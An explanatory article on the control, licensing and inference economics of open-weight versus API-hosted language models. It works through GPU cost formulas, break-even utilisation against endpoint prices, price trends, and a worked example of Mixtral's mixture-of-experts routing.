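# Open-weight and API-hosted language models: compute, access and what comparisons between them show

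## Three ways to run a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a passage, calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. ChatGPT and similar assistants write their answers this way.

The program's calculations depend on a long list of numbers called parameters. The developer sets these numbers by training, which means running the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its predictions. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences another, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. Running the finished model to produce text is called inference. It requires a file of weights, software to do the arithmetic, and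 a machine with enough memory to hold the file, usually one with graphics processors (GPUs).

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a suitable machine can run the model. Otherwise, outside users must send their text to a computer operated by the developer or one of its partners, which returns the model's output.

### Settings that shape the output

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

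p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that governs how much chance enters the choice. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature moves them to 0.94 and 0.06; doubling it moves them to 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature nears zero, the software picks the likeliest token every time. Temperature is one of several sampling settings, the rules by which software picks a token from the probabilities.

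The log probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, here about −0.22 for the more likely token and −1.61 for the other. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. Someone with these numbers can see how close the model came to a different answer, which they couldn't see from the text alone.

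A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's text, such as to keep answers short or refuse certain requests. The company running the service often writes it, and the user often never sees it. Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Using four bits per weight instead of sixteen, for example, shrinks the weights to about a quarter of their size but may reduce quality. Models come in two broad designs. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, so the parameters it uses for each token (its active parameters) are far fewer than its total.

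### The routes

Self-hosting means downloading the trained parameters of an open-weight model and running the model on hardware that the user owns or rents and controls. Users usually download the parameters from Hugging Face, which has more than 3 million models, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Running a model on a rented cloud machine counts as self-hosting provided the user installs the inference software and chooses the settings.

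Many people who want to use an open-weight model don't have a machine that can hold it, or don't want to maintain one. They can instead pay a provider, a company that runs the model and sells access to it, usually at a price per token. The user's program sends text to the provider's API (application programming interface, a way for one program to communicate with another) and receives text in return. Dozens of providers may offer the same open-weight model. Each provider's live service for a model is called an endpoint and has its own software, settings and price.

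The third way is to rent a closed model, whose weights stay with its developer or the developer's chosen partners. To the user, this looks almost the same as renting an open-weight model, because both involve sending text to an API, getting text back and paying per token. But only the developer and its partners can offer a service with a closed model's weights, so nobody else can set up a rival one.

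A model can move from one category to another. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, first sold its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own applications and API, and promised in the Kimi launch post to release the weights by 4 November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company then put them on Hugging Face. Until then, K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model. Customers who have stayed with Moonshot's API now rent an open-weight model, even if their own set-up hasn't changed.

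### Who controls what

The table shows what a user typically controls with each way of running a model. Terms differ between companies, so the two rental columns list the usual ones. Fine-tuning, in the fifth row, means training a finished model further on the user's own examples.

| | Self-hosting an open-weight model | Renting an open-weight model from a provider | Renting a closed model from its developer |
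|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | User keeps the file and decides when to change it | Provider chooses the copy, its quantization and the software around it | Developer chooses; dated version names help where it offers them |
| System prompt | User writes all of it | User writes one; provider may add to it | User writes one; developer may add to it |
| Sampling settings | All of them | Those the provider exposes | Those the developer exposes |
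| Log probabilities | Available for every possible token | Only if the provider returns them, often for a few top tokens | Only if the developer returns them; many services give none |
| Fine-tuning | Any method the hardware and licence allow | Only if the provider offers it | Only if the developer offers it, and the new weights stay on its side |
| Where data goes | Machines the user controls | The provider's servers, under its terms | The servers of the developer or its cloud partner |
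| How long the model lasts | As long as the user keeps the file and a machine to run it | Until the provider drops it; the user can then try another provider or self-host | Until the developer retires it |

The middle column has much more in common with the right-hand column than with the left. A renter of open weights is clearly better off than a renter of a closed model only in the last row. This matters because renting can undermine the reasons people give for wanting open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability, modifiability, data privacy, security, ownership of implementation decisions, and cost. Renting open weights can preserve the full cost advantage, but the data leaves the user's premises, the provider makes the implementation decisions, and the user can modify the model only through the options the provider offers. The user can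 still audit a downloaded copy, but the findings apply to the endpoint only if the provider runs the same weights in the same way.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) states that a user with an open-weight model and sufficient computing resources can run a known version that stays fixed. The computing resources matter because the published weights alone don't determine what a provider's endpoint returns. The output also depends on quantization, hardware and software versions, which the paper notes can all alter a model's behaviour, and a customer learns about them only if the provider discloses them.

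Their account of closed models supports much of the right-hand column. They know of no developer that lets users specify an exact version, commits to keeping old versions available and gives assurances that it has done both. They also say that most closed models people reach through chat interfaces have a hidden, undocumented system prompt. Their argument about log probabilities covers only systems that take in text and return only text, which is how they define closed models. Some commercial APIs return log probabilities for a handful of tokens, so the restriction on those services is only partial.

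Renting an open-weight model still has advantages, mostly because the customer can leave the provider. A customer who dislikes one provider's price or reliability can take the same model to another, and one who distrusts an endpoint can, with enough hardware, run the published weights and compare. No single company can withdraw the model from everyone. But someone who chose open weights to keep medical records in the building, or to rerun an experiment on an identical system three years later, can't do either with an endpoint alone.

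### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but open-source and open-weight models differ in what comes with the weights and what the licence permits.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It asks for the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, and it holds that these freedoms mean little without the materials a person would need to change the system. For a machine-learning model it names these as:

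- the parameters;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

An open-weight release need supply only the parameters and enough code to run them.

*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), requires developers to share the training data that they may lawfully share, but lets them describe the rest, such as patient records. Some critics want all of the data released, because without it nobody can fully reproduce or inspect the model. In the questions and answers published with the definition, the OSI replies that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a small niche of models trained only on open data and exclude it from fields like medicine. Both sides agree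 that releasing the weights alone is not enough to make a model open source.

Hardly any prominent release meets even the looser standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe. Mozilla prints the ten points of the OSI's older definition beside this result, although that definition concerns ordinary software and none of its ten headings mentions data. The second point is relevant because it requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. There was no settled view of what that form is for a trained model, so the OSI wrote its AI definition, and its answer includes information about the data. A release can therefore have a licence that satisfies the software definition and still not qualify as open-source AI.

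The French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, under Apache 2.0, a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Mixtral still failed when volunteers tested existing models against the OSI's new definition, as did Llama 2 from Meta, Grok from X and Phi-2 from Microsoft. The models that passed included Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The OSI describes these results as part of drafting the definition and does not treat them as certificates. Mozilla cites a more recent effort to publish everything, in which a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

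Open-weight models also differ in their licences. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT lets people use, alter and resell a model with few conditions. Other licences let people download a model but restrict how they use it. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in September 2026 under its own licence, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models. A company planning to sell a service built on such a model has to read the licence, which may not allow this even if the model is called "open".

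How common licence restrictions are depends on which models one counts. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a study with preliminary results from October 2025, found Apache 2.0 or MIT licences on 28% of the models in a Hugging Face sample and an "unknown" licence on 58%. It also found that use-restricting licences were growing more common, especially among flagship models. By contrast, *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, an August 2026 report by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, cites a Hugging Face count in which more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences. These figures are compatible because Hugging Face holds a vast number of carelessly labelled uploads, while a company that releases a large model in the hope that businesses will build on it has good reason to state generous terms.

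### Who offers what in December 2026

The main closed model families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on a common index on 3 December and found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model, some months behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was the top open-weight model from the United States. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that most of the top open models on Hugging Face by popularity are from Chinese families, which include Alibaba's Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. Other prominent open model families are Z.ai's GLM, Mistral's models and Nvidia's Nemotron.

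Gillin reports that open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, is at the top of that range, with 2.8 trillion total parameters and about 104 billion active. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, one of the most popular releases of the year, has about a hundredth as many total parameters as K3.1 Pro.

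Open models can be very large, but most downloads are of small ones, which gives some basis for equating "open" with "small". The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, citing Hugging Face's summer survey, reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion for 1%. Downloads are a poor guide to which models exist, and also to how much each is used, because a provider can download a giant model once and serve it to thousands of customers. In every month from January to July 2026, the largest new open model from a Chinese laboratory had at least 754 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the leading closed models are larger still, because their developers generally do not publish parameter counts.

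Most people can download the largest open-weight models for free but don't have the hardware to run them. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that even Mistral's quantized version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs. Anyone without such a machine will have to rent one, or pay a provider to run the model and accept the provider's settings.

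## Calculating the hardware and the cost

Anyone comparing their own machine with a provider's endpoint can estimate most of the cost by calculation. The cost of a token is the time a set of GPUs takes to produce it, multiplied by the rent on those GPUs. Rents are easy to look up. The time depends on the model, the chips and, most of all, the number of people using the model at once.

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the time from the chips' specifications. The simplest case is a dense model on one GPU with short prompts. Mixture-of-experts models need modified formulas because they use only some of their parameters for each token.

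### Reading and arithmetic

To produce a token, a GPU reads every parameter from its memory and performs about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. A server can do this for several requests in one step, and each request then gains one token. The length of a step depends on five quantities:

- N, the number of parameters in the model;
- p, the number of bytes that store each parameter (2 bytes at 16 bits);
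- B, the memory bandwidth, or how many bytes the GPU can read from its memory per second;
- C, the number of arithmetic operations the GPU can perform per second;
- b, the batch size, or how many requests share the step.

Reading the parameters takes pN/B seconds and the arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds. A GPU can read and calculate at the same time, so only the longer of the two matters:

token latency = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

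Token latency is how long each user waits for the next token. Since a step produces b tokens, dividing by b gives the GPU time that each token uses up:

GPU seconds per token = max( pN/(bB) , 2N/C )

The whole batch shares a single reading of the parameters, so the first term shrinks as requests join. The second term does not, because every request needs its own arithmetic. Adding requests therefore makes tokens cheaper until the two terms are equal, which happens at a batch size of

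b* = pC / 2B

N cancels, so in this simple case the best batch size depends on the chip and the number of bits, not on the model's size. An extra request makes no one wait longer as long as the batch is smaller than b*. Beyond that point it slows every user down and saves no money, so an operator with that much traffic should start a second copy of the model.

Erdil's main example is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. It can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.3 terabytes per second, which puts b* at about 303. With only one request, the arithmetic takes about a three-hundredth as long as the reading, and the arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time. One user can't easily keep them busy, because the model needs each token before it can calculate the next. Memory bandwidth therefore limits generation speed for a single user, and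 a chip with twice the arithmetic power but the same bandwidth would be no faster for that user.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs

Llama 3 70B, for example, is a dense model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits, its weights take up 140 GB. Two H100s could hold them with 20 GB to spare, but four provide 320 GB, which leaves room for many conversations. If each GPU rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, the four-GPU server costs $8 an hour. We ignore for now the delay as the GPUs exchange results.

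Together the four GPUs read 13.2 terabytes per second, so reading the 140 GB takes 10.6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one request takes about 0.035 milliseconds. A single user therefore receives 94 tokens per second. At that rate, a million tokens takes 2.95 hours and costs about $23.60.

If 303 requests shared each step, the same formula would put the cost at about 8 cents. Memory runs out long before that. To produce each new token, the model draws on all the earlier tokens of the conversation, and the server keeps intermediate results for them in memory so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. This store is the KV cache (the letters stand for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result it holds). Its size for one request is

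KV cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × context length × bytes per number

Layers are the successive stages of the network, heads are parallel units within each layer that relate a token to earlier ones, and context length is the number of tokens in the conversation so far. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes about 0.33 MB of memory, so a context of 8,192 tokens takes about 2.7 GB.

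The 180 GB left over after the weights can hold the caches for 67 such requests. At each step the GPUs read the weights once and all 67 caches, which together fill nearly all their memory, and this takes about 24 milliseconds. Each user gets 41 tokens per second, less than half the speed a lone user gets, but the server produces about 2,760 in total. Generating a million tokens takes six minutes and costs about $0.80.

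Sharing has cut the cost by a factor of 29, but it can't cut it much further. Of the $0.80, about $0.35 is for reading the weights and $0.45 is for reading the caches. Serving more requests at once would reduce only the first amount, because each conversation has its own cache. Doubling the server to eight GPUs would let it handle 186 requests at once and lower the cost to about $0.58, if 186 people wanted to use it at the same time.

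With very long contexts, reading the cache becomes the main cost. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters whose cache takes about 360 KB per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, the GPUs must read 36 GB of cache to generate each new token. Once more than seven requests share a step, their caches are together larger than the model's weights, and reading them costs $6.06 per million output tokens whatever the batch size. Designers can shrink the cache by changing the network's architecture. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed cache of about 60 KB per token. This requires more arithmetic, but Erdil estimates that it makes the model around six times cheaper to run at that context length.

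### How well the calculation matches real services

Real servers split a model across several GPUs, so each GPU reads only part of it. But in every layer the GPUs have to stop about four times to combine their partial results, and these pauses get longer as GPUs are added. Beyond a certain number, adding another GPU slows the model down. Under the simpler of Erdil's two models of multi-GPU inference, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s.

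Erdil compared the model with 2024 figures from Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures the speed and price of endpoints. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips, Fireworks, served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million. Erdil concluded that both speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum, and that providers charged less than twice what the GPUs cost to rent.

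The theory also predicts that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, if designers add layers in the usual way as they enlarge their models. Given 400 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model, it predicts 135 for a 70-billion one and 56 for a 405-billion one, close to what the leading providers achieved. Google's PaLM models fit even better, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

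The detailed version, which adds limits on how fast GPUs can communicate, matches real services less closely. The best service for Llama 3 70B was faster for its price than this version allows, even with the weights stored at 8 bits. Erdil suggests that the provider used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single step. If the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, this can halve the time per token, which would make the observed service possible. This is a plausible guess, but outsiders could not see the provider's software, and Erdil notes that the provider may instead have had faster code for communication between GPUs.

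Erdil writes that the model was never fitted to data, which is true only of the curves relating cost to speed. To predict which point on a curve a provider would choose, Erdil picked the value customers place on speed that agreed with the Artificial Analysis data. The predictions of particular prices are therefore weaker evidence than the predictions of which combinations of cost and speed are possible. All the evidence comes from models and chips of 2024 or earlier. It supports using the formulas for estimates accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough for only some decisions about self-hosting.

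### The break-even point

The server in the example costs $8 an hour whether or not anyone is using it. Over a month of 730 hours that comes to $5,840, and if it ran full the whole time it would produce about 7.3 billion tokens. Its utilisation is the share of those tokens that people actually use. If c is the cost per million tokens on a full server and P is what a provider charges per million, self-hosting pays when

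utilisation > c / P

The CUNY AI Lab, which supplies language models to students and staff at the City University of New York, published a comparison of output prices as of 13 July 2026. The table compares the server's $0.80 with some of those prices.

| Rented model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per month to cover the rent | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | $0.87 | 6.7 billion | 92% |
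| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | $3.49 | 1.7 billion | 23% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $4.40 | 1.3 billion | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | $12.00 | 490 million | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | $25.00 | 230 million | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | $30.00 | 190 million | 3% |

If each member of an organisation generated 20,000 output tokens per working day, it would take about 1,100 people to reach seven per cent, or 490 million tokens a month. Matching DeepSeek's price would take some 15,000 people, with their requests spread almost evenly through the day and night. An automated job that reads documents around the clock could generate that many tokens without any users, and this kind of steady work suits self-hosting best.

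The comparison makes sense only for work that Llama 3 70B does well enough. All the rented models in the table are newer and more capable, and V4 Pro has more than twenty times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. Self-hosting for a harder task would require a larger model and a larger server. The CUNY AI Lab itself, which serves a university with about 225,000 degree-seeking students, runs nearly all its applications on open-weight models and chose to rent access to them from outside providers.

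### What the calculation leaves out

Some of the missing items can be estimated, and most of them raise the cost. Chips don't sustain their advertised speeds. Erdil assumes they sustain 75% of the advertised memory bandwidth and 70% of the advertised arithmetic speed. That lengthens the 24-millisecond step to 32 milliseconds, and by Erdil's figures, communication between four GPUs adds about 4 more. Together, these delays raise the cost from $0.80 to $1.20 per million tokens.

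The rent of $2 an hour is also out of date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for mid-October in an index of actual transactions, and a median of $3.53 in a sample of 36 advertised rates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that would-be renters struggle to find a cluster at all. At $2.74 an hour, the cost rises again, to $1.64. A self-hoster then can't match a price of $0.87 even with a full server, but needs only 14% utilisation to match $12. Whether self-hosting is cheaper than the cheapest endpoints therefore depends on every assumption, but the case for replacing an expensive closed model still holds when the cost doubles.

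Quantization makes self-hosting cheaper and reduces the number of GPUs needed. In Erdil's estimates for Llama 3 70B with short contexts, efficient set-ups cost $0.70 per million tokens on 13 GPUs with 16-bit weights, $0.37 on 7 GPUs with 8-bit weights, and $0.23 on 4 GPUs with 4-bit weights. These figures don't account for any loss of accuracy.

The server also has to process the prompt. It has all the prompt's tokens from the start and can process many at once, so its arithmetic units stay much busier than when it generates an answer. Erdil estimates that an input token costs about a third as much as an output token, which matched the ratio in OpenAI's 2024 prices for GPT-4o. Prompts can still account for most of the cost because they are often much longer than the answers. On Erdil's figures, if the chips run at half their sustained arithmetic speed while processing prompts, input costs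 about $0.22 per million tokens. A request with a 7,500-token prompt and a 500-token answer then costs about $0.0017 for the prompt and $0.0004 for the answer.

Providers charge for input too, so the comparison should include it for both the API and the self-hosted server. devtake, quoting DeepSeek's price list from before the summer, gives $0.435 per million input tokens for V4 Pro. At that rate the same request costs about $0.0037 through the API, and the server breaks even at 55% utilisation instead of 92%. But DeepSeek charged less than half a cent per million tokens for input that it had already processed and kept in a cache. If an application sent the same long instructions with every request, they would add almost nothing to the API bill, and most of the self-hoster's advantage would disappear.

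Staff and spare capacity add costs beyond the chips that run the model. Suppose an engineer who costs $10,000 a month spends half their time on the server, and the organisation keeps a second server in case the first one fails. The monthly bill rises from $5,840 to $16,680. At an API price of $12 per million tokens, the organisation now has to use about 1.4 billion tokens a month to break even, nearly three times as many as before.

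The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, can use many times more tokens than models that answer directly. If one model's tokens are half the price of another's but it uses three times as many, it costs 50% more to run. A cheaper model that fails more often also adds the cost of retries and of people's time checking the work. A fair test would run the same tasks on both systems and divide each system's total cost by the number of tasks it completed correctly.

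### Why providers are usually cheaper

A provider can rent the same GPUs and download the same weights as a self-hoster. It differs mainly in having more customers, which helps it fill its batches, and by the formulas full batches greatly reduce the cost per token. Running the example server for one conversation at a time costs almost thirty times as much per token as keeping it full. Erdil advises operators with too few requests to get as close to the best batch size as their traffic allows.

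Having many customers also makes demand steadier. Suppose requests arrive independently and an operator wants enough capacity for all but rare peaks. In a simple statistical model, the number of requests in progress varies by about the square root of its average, and an operator who allows for three times that variation will seldom run short. An office that averages 4 requests at a time needs room for 10, so it uses 40% of its capacity. A provider that averages 400 needs room for 460 and uses 87%. Even if the provider charged twice its cost, the office would save nothing by running its own server, because it would be paying for more than twice as much capacity per request.

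Requests aren't independent, because people in the same country tend to work at the same hours. A global provider can use hardware that is idle during one region's night to serve another region's daytime requests, but this only partly evens out demand. DeepSeek charges double during Beijing office hours, except for two hours at lunchtime, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*.

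Providers also gain from engineering. Erdil calculates that speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B about 66% faster at the same cost per token, and doubts that providers without it can compete. Self-hosters can use the technique through free software, but a provider can spread the work of tuning it over thousands of customers.

Self-hosting can still be the better choice if the server is busy all day, if the organisation already owns GPUs that would otherwise sit idle, or if no provider offers the model it needs. Some organisations will accept a higher cost because their data must stay on the premises, and they can use the break-even calculation to see how much that requirement costs.

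### How price changes move the break-even point

A server may be in use for several years, and rental prices can change a lot in that time. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 750-fold, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

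Suppose a self-hoster starts out competing with a price of $12 and the price of equally good results falls 13-fold a year. The utilisation needed to break even, using the original $0.80, rises from 7% to 24% after six months and 87% after a year. If r is the yearly factor by which prices fall, even a full server stops paying after

years = ln(P/c) / ln(r)

which here is slightly over one year. For a starting price of $4.40 it is eight months.

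Other measurements give slower rates. Mozilla found that the list price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or only threefold a year. At that rate the server competing with $12 would have about two and a half years. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price of a given capability fell very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and warned that the fall could slow because models below some size are probably too small for the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold for token prices at some levels of performance. The rate depends on the task, its difficulty, and whether researchers measure the price of a token or the cost of a right answer. A buyer planning for several years would do better to try a range of rates than to rely on one.

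Self-hosters can share in some of the decline. Part of it comes from better models that reach the same score with less computation. When developers release the weights of such a model, a self-hoster can run it on the same GPUs. A self-hosted system loses value so quickly when both its model and its hardware stay the same. Competitors also benefit from newer chips, though more slowly. Erdil found that each generation of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the V100 to the H100, raised speed at a given cost by about 25%.

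Rental prices for a particular model can also rise. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which sets the hardest target in the table, originally cost $3.48 per million output tokens, according to devtake, before the company made a 75% discount permanent. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* reports that on 16 August 2026 the price rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. Fortune (2026) reports that the smaller V4 Flash went from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak, still far below the $50 that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5. The steepest rise was for cached input. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) gives a peak price of 0.3 yuan per million tokens, 12 times the old price.

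For the example server, these changes raised the break-even point against V4 Pro from 23% utilisation at the original price to 92% after the discount, then lowered it to 20% at peak hours and 41% at other times. The changes took place between April and August, while the server's costs stayed the same. Someone who rejected self-hosting in July because of DeepSeek's price had reason to redo the calculation a month later.

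Mozilla describes the August increase as the first rise in the list price of an open model. Yicai Global suggests otherwise, reporting that Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, had already raised its API fees three times that year and Tencent Cloud twice. It links the increases to a shortage of computing power. A shortage also raises GPU rents, so self-hosters who rent by the hour may pay more as the endpoint's price rises. Those who own their GPUs, or rent them on a long fixed-price contract, are better protected.

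Customers of an open-weight model can also use another provider. On 4 December, *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (overfeed.news, 2026) listed the April version of V4 Pro at $1.51 per million output tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. That is below even DeepSeek's off-peak price for the August version, and it puts the example server's break-even point at 53%. The input price on the same listing moved between $0.53 and $0.89 within a week. An operator who rents GPUs by the hour can shut the server down whenever an endpoint becomes cheaper, but one who has bought the machine has already spent most of the money.

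## Mixtral and the mixture-of-experts trade

The calculation for Llama 3 70B assumed that every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs as much memory as a large model but only as much computation as a smaller one. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how many people share the machine.

Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, is a useful example because its design is simple and its dimensions are public. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mixtral of Experts* as the first mixture-of-experts network to reach state-of-the-art performance among open models.

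### One layer, step by step

Mixtral represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block transforms each token's list separately. A dense model has one feed-forward block per layer, while Mixtral has eight, called experts, which have the same shape but different weights.

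A small network called the router decides which experts to use. For a token with the list x, the second stage goes as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a matrix W_g, which gives eight scores, one per expert.
2. It keeps the two highest scores and replaces the other six with minus infinity.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. This is the same exponential formula that turns token scores into probabilities, at a temperature of 1. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero.
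4. The two chosen experts process x, and the layer adds their outputs together, each multiplied by its weight.

As an equation, with E_i(x) for the output of expert i:

y = Σ_i Softmax(Top2(x · W_g))_i · E_i(x)

Suppose the eight scores are 0.3, 2.1, −0.5, 1.0, 0.2, 1.4, −1.2 and 0.6. The router keeps the two highest, 2.1 for expert 2 and 1.4 for expert 6. The softmax gives expert 2 a weight of e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^1.4) = 0.67 and expert 6 a weight of 0.33. If the first number in expert 2's output is 0.50 and the first in expert 6's is −0.10, the first number in the layer's output is 0.67 × 0.50 − 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.30.

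The software doesn't run the other six experts, because it would only multiply their outputs by zero. But each layer has its own router and eight experts, and the routers may select different experts for the next token. Over a few sentences the model is likely to use every expert, so the server must keep them all in memory.

### Counting the parameters

Each expert consists of three 4,096-by-14,336 matrices, which together contain 176 million parameters. The other dimensions that Jiang and colleagues publish are enough to calculate the remaining parameter counts.

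| Part of the model | Size | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 176 million each, 8 in each of 32 layers | 45.1 | 11.3 |
| Attention | 42 million in each of 32 layers | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Input and output embeddings | 2 × 32,000 tokens × 4,096 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 46.7 | 12.9 |

The embeddings convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. The routers have about a million parameters in total, too few to show up in the table.

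Mixtral 8x7B has fewer than the 56 billion parameters that "eight times 7 billion" suggests, because only its feed-forward blocks are copied eight times. With a single expert per layer, it would have 7.2 billion parameters, of which 1.6 billion are attention and embeddings. All eight experts share those 1.6 billion. Each token uses two experts per layer, so the active count is nearly 13 billion, not the 7 billion the name implies.

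At 16 bits per parameter, Mixtral's weights take up 93 GB, which is more than one 80 GB H100 can hold. At 4 bits they take up 23 GB, which barely fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. The KV cache is small, at 0.13 MB per token, but a full context of 32,768 tokens adds another 4.3 GB. A dense model with 12.9 billion parameters would need only 26 GB for its weights at 16 bits, or 6 GB at 4 bits.

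### When sparsity saves money

Sparsity always reduces the arithmetic in a step, because each token uses only 12.9 billion parameters. Its effect on the time spent reading weights depends on the batch, because different users' tokens go to different experts.

If the router spreads tokens evenly, a given token misses a given expert with probability 6/8, or 0.75. All b tokens in a batch miss it with probability 0.75^b. The average number of experts that the server has to read in each layer is therefore

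8 × (1 − 0.75^b)

The next table converts these parameter counts to gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. It compares Mixtral with two hypothetical dense models, one with as many parameters as Mixtral uses per token and one with as many as Mixtral stores.

| Requests in the batch | Experts read per layer | Mixtral, GB read per token | Dense 12.9B, GB read per token | Dense 46.7B, GB read per token |
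|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

A single user gets the full benefit, because Mixtral reads no more weights per token than the small dense model. Two H100s could generate about 256 tokens per second, versus about 71 for the large dense model. With eight simultaneous requests, most of that advantage is gone, and with sixteen, the server reads practically the whole model at every step. From then on, Mixtral needs as much GPU time per token as a dense model with 46.7 billion parameters, because the GPUs could have done the arithmetic it saves while reading the weights.

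The arithmetic saving starts to matter only with much bigger batches. Erdil's formula for the best batch size gave about 303 for a dense model on H100s. For an MoE model that reads all its weights, the same reasoning gives

b* = (pC / 2B) × (total parameters / active parameters)

The large dense model's cost per token stops falling at 303 simultaneous requests. Mixtral's keeps falling until about 1,100, where it matches the small dense model's. Mixtral's cost per token therefore corresponds to 12.9 billion parameters for a provider with enough traffic or for a single user, and to more parameters at loads in between.

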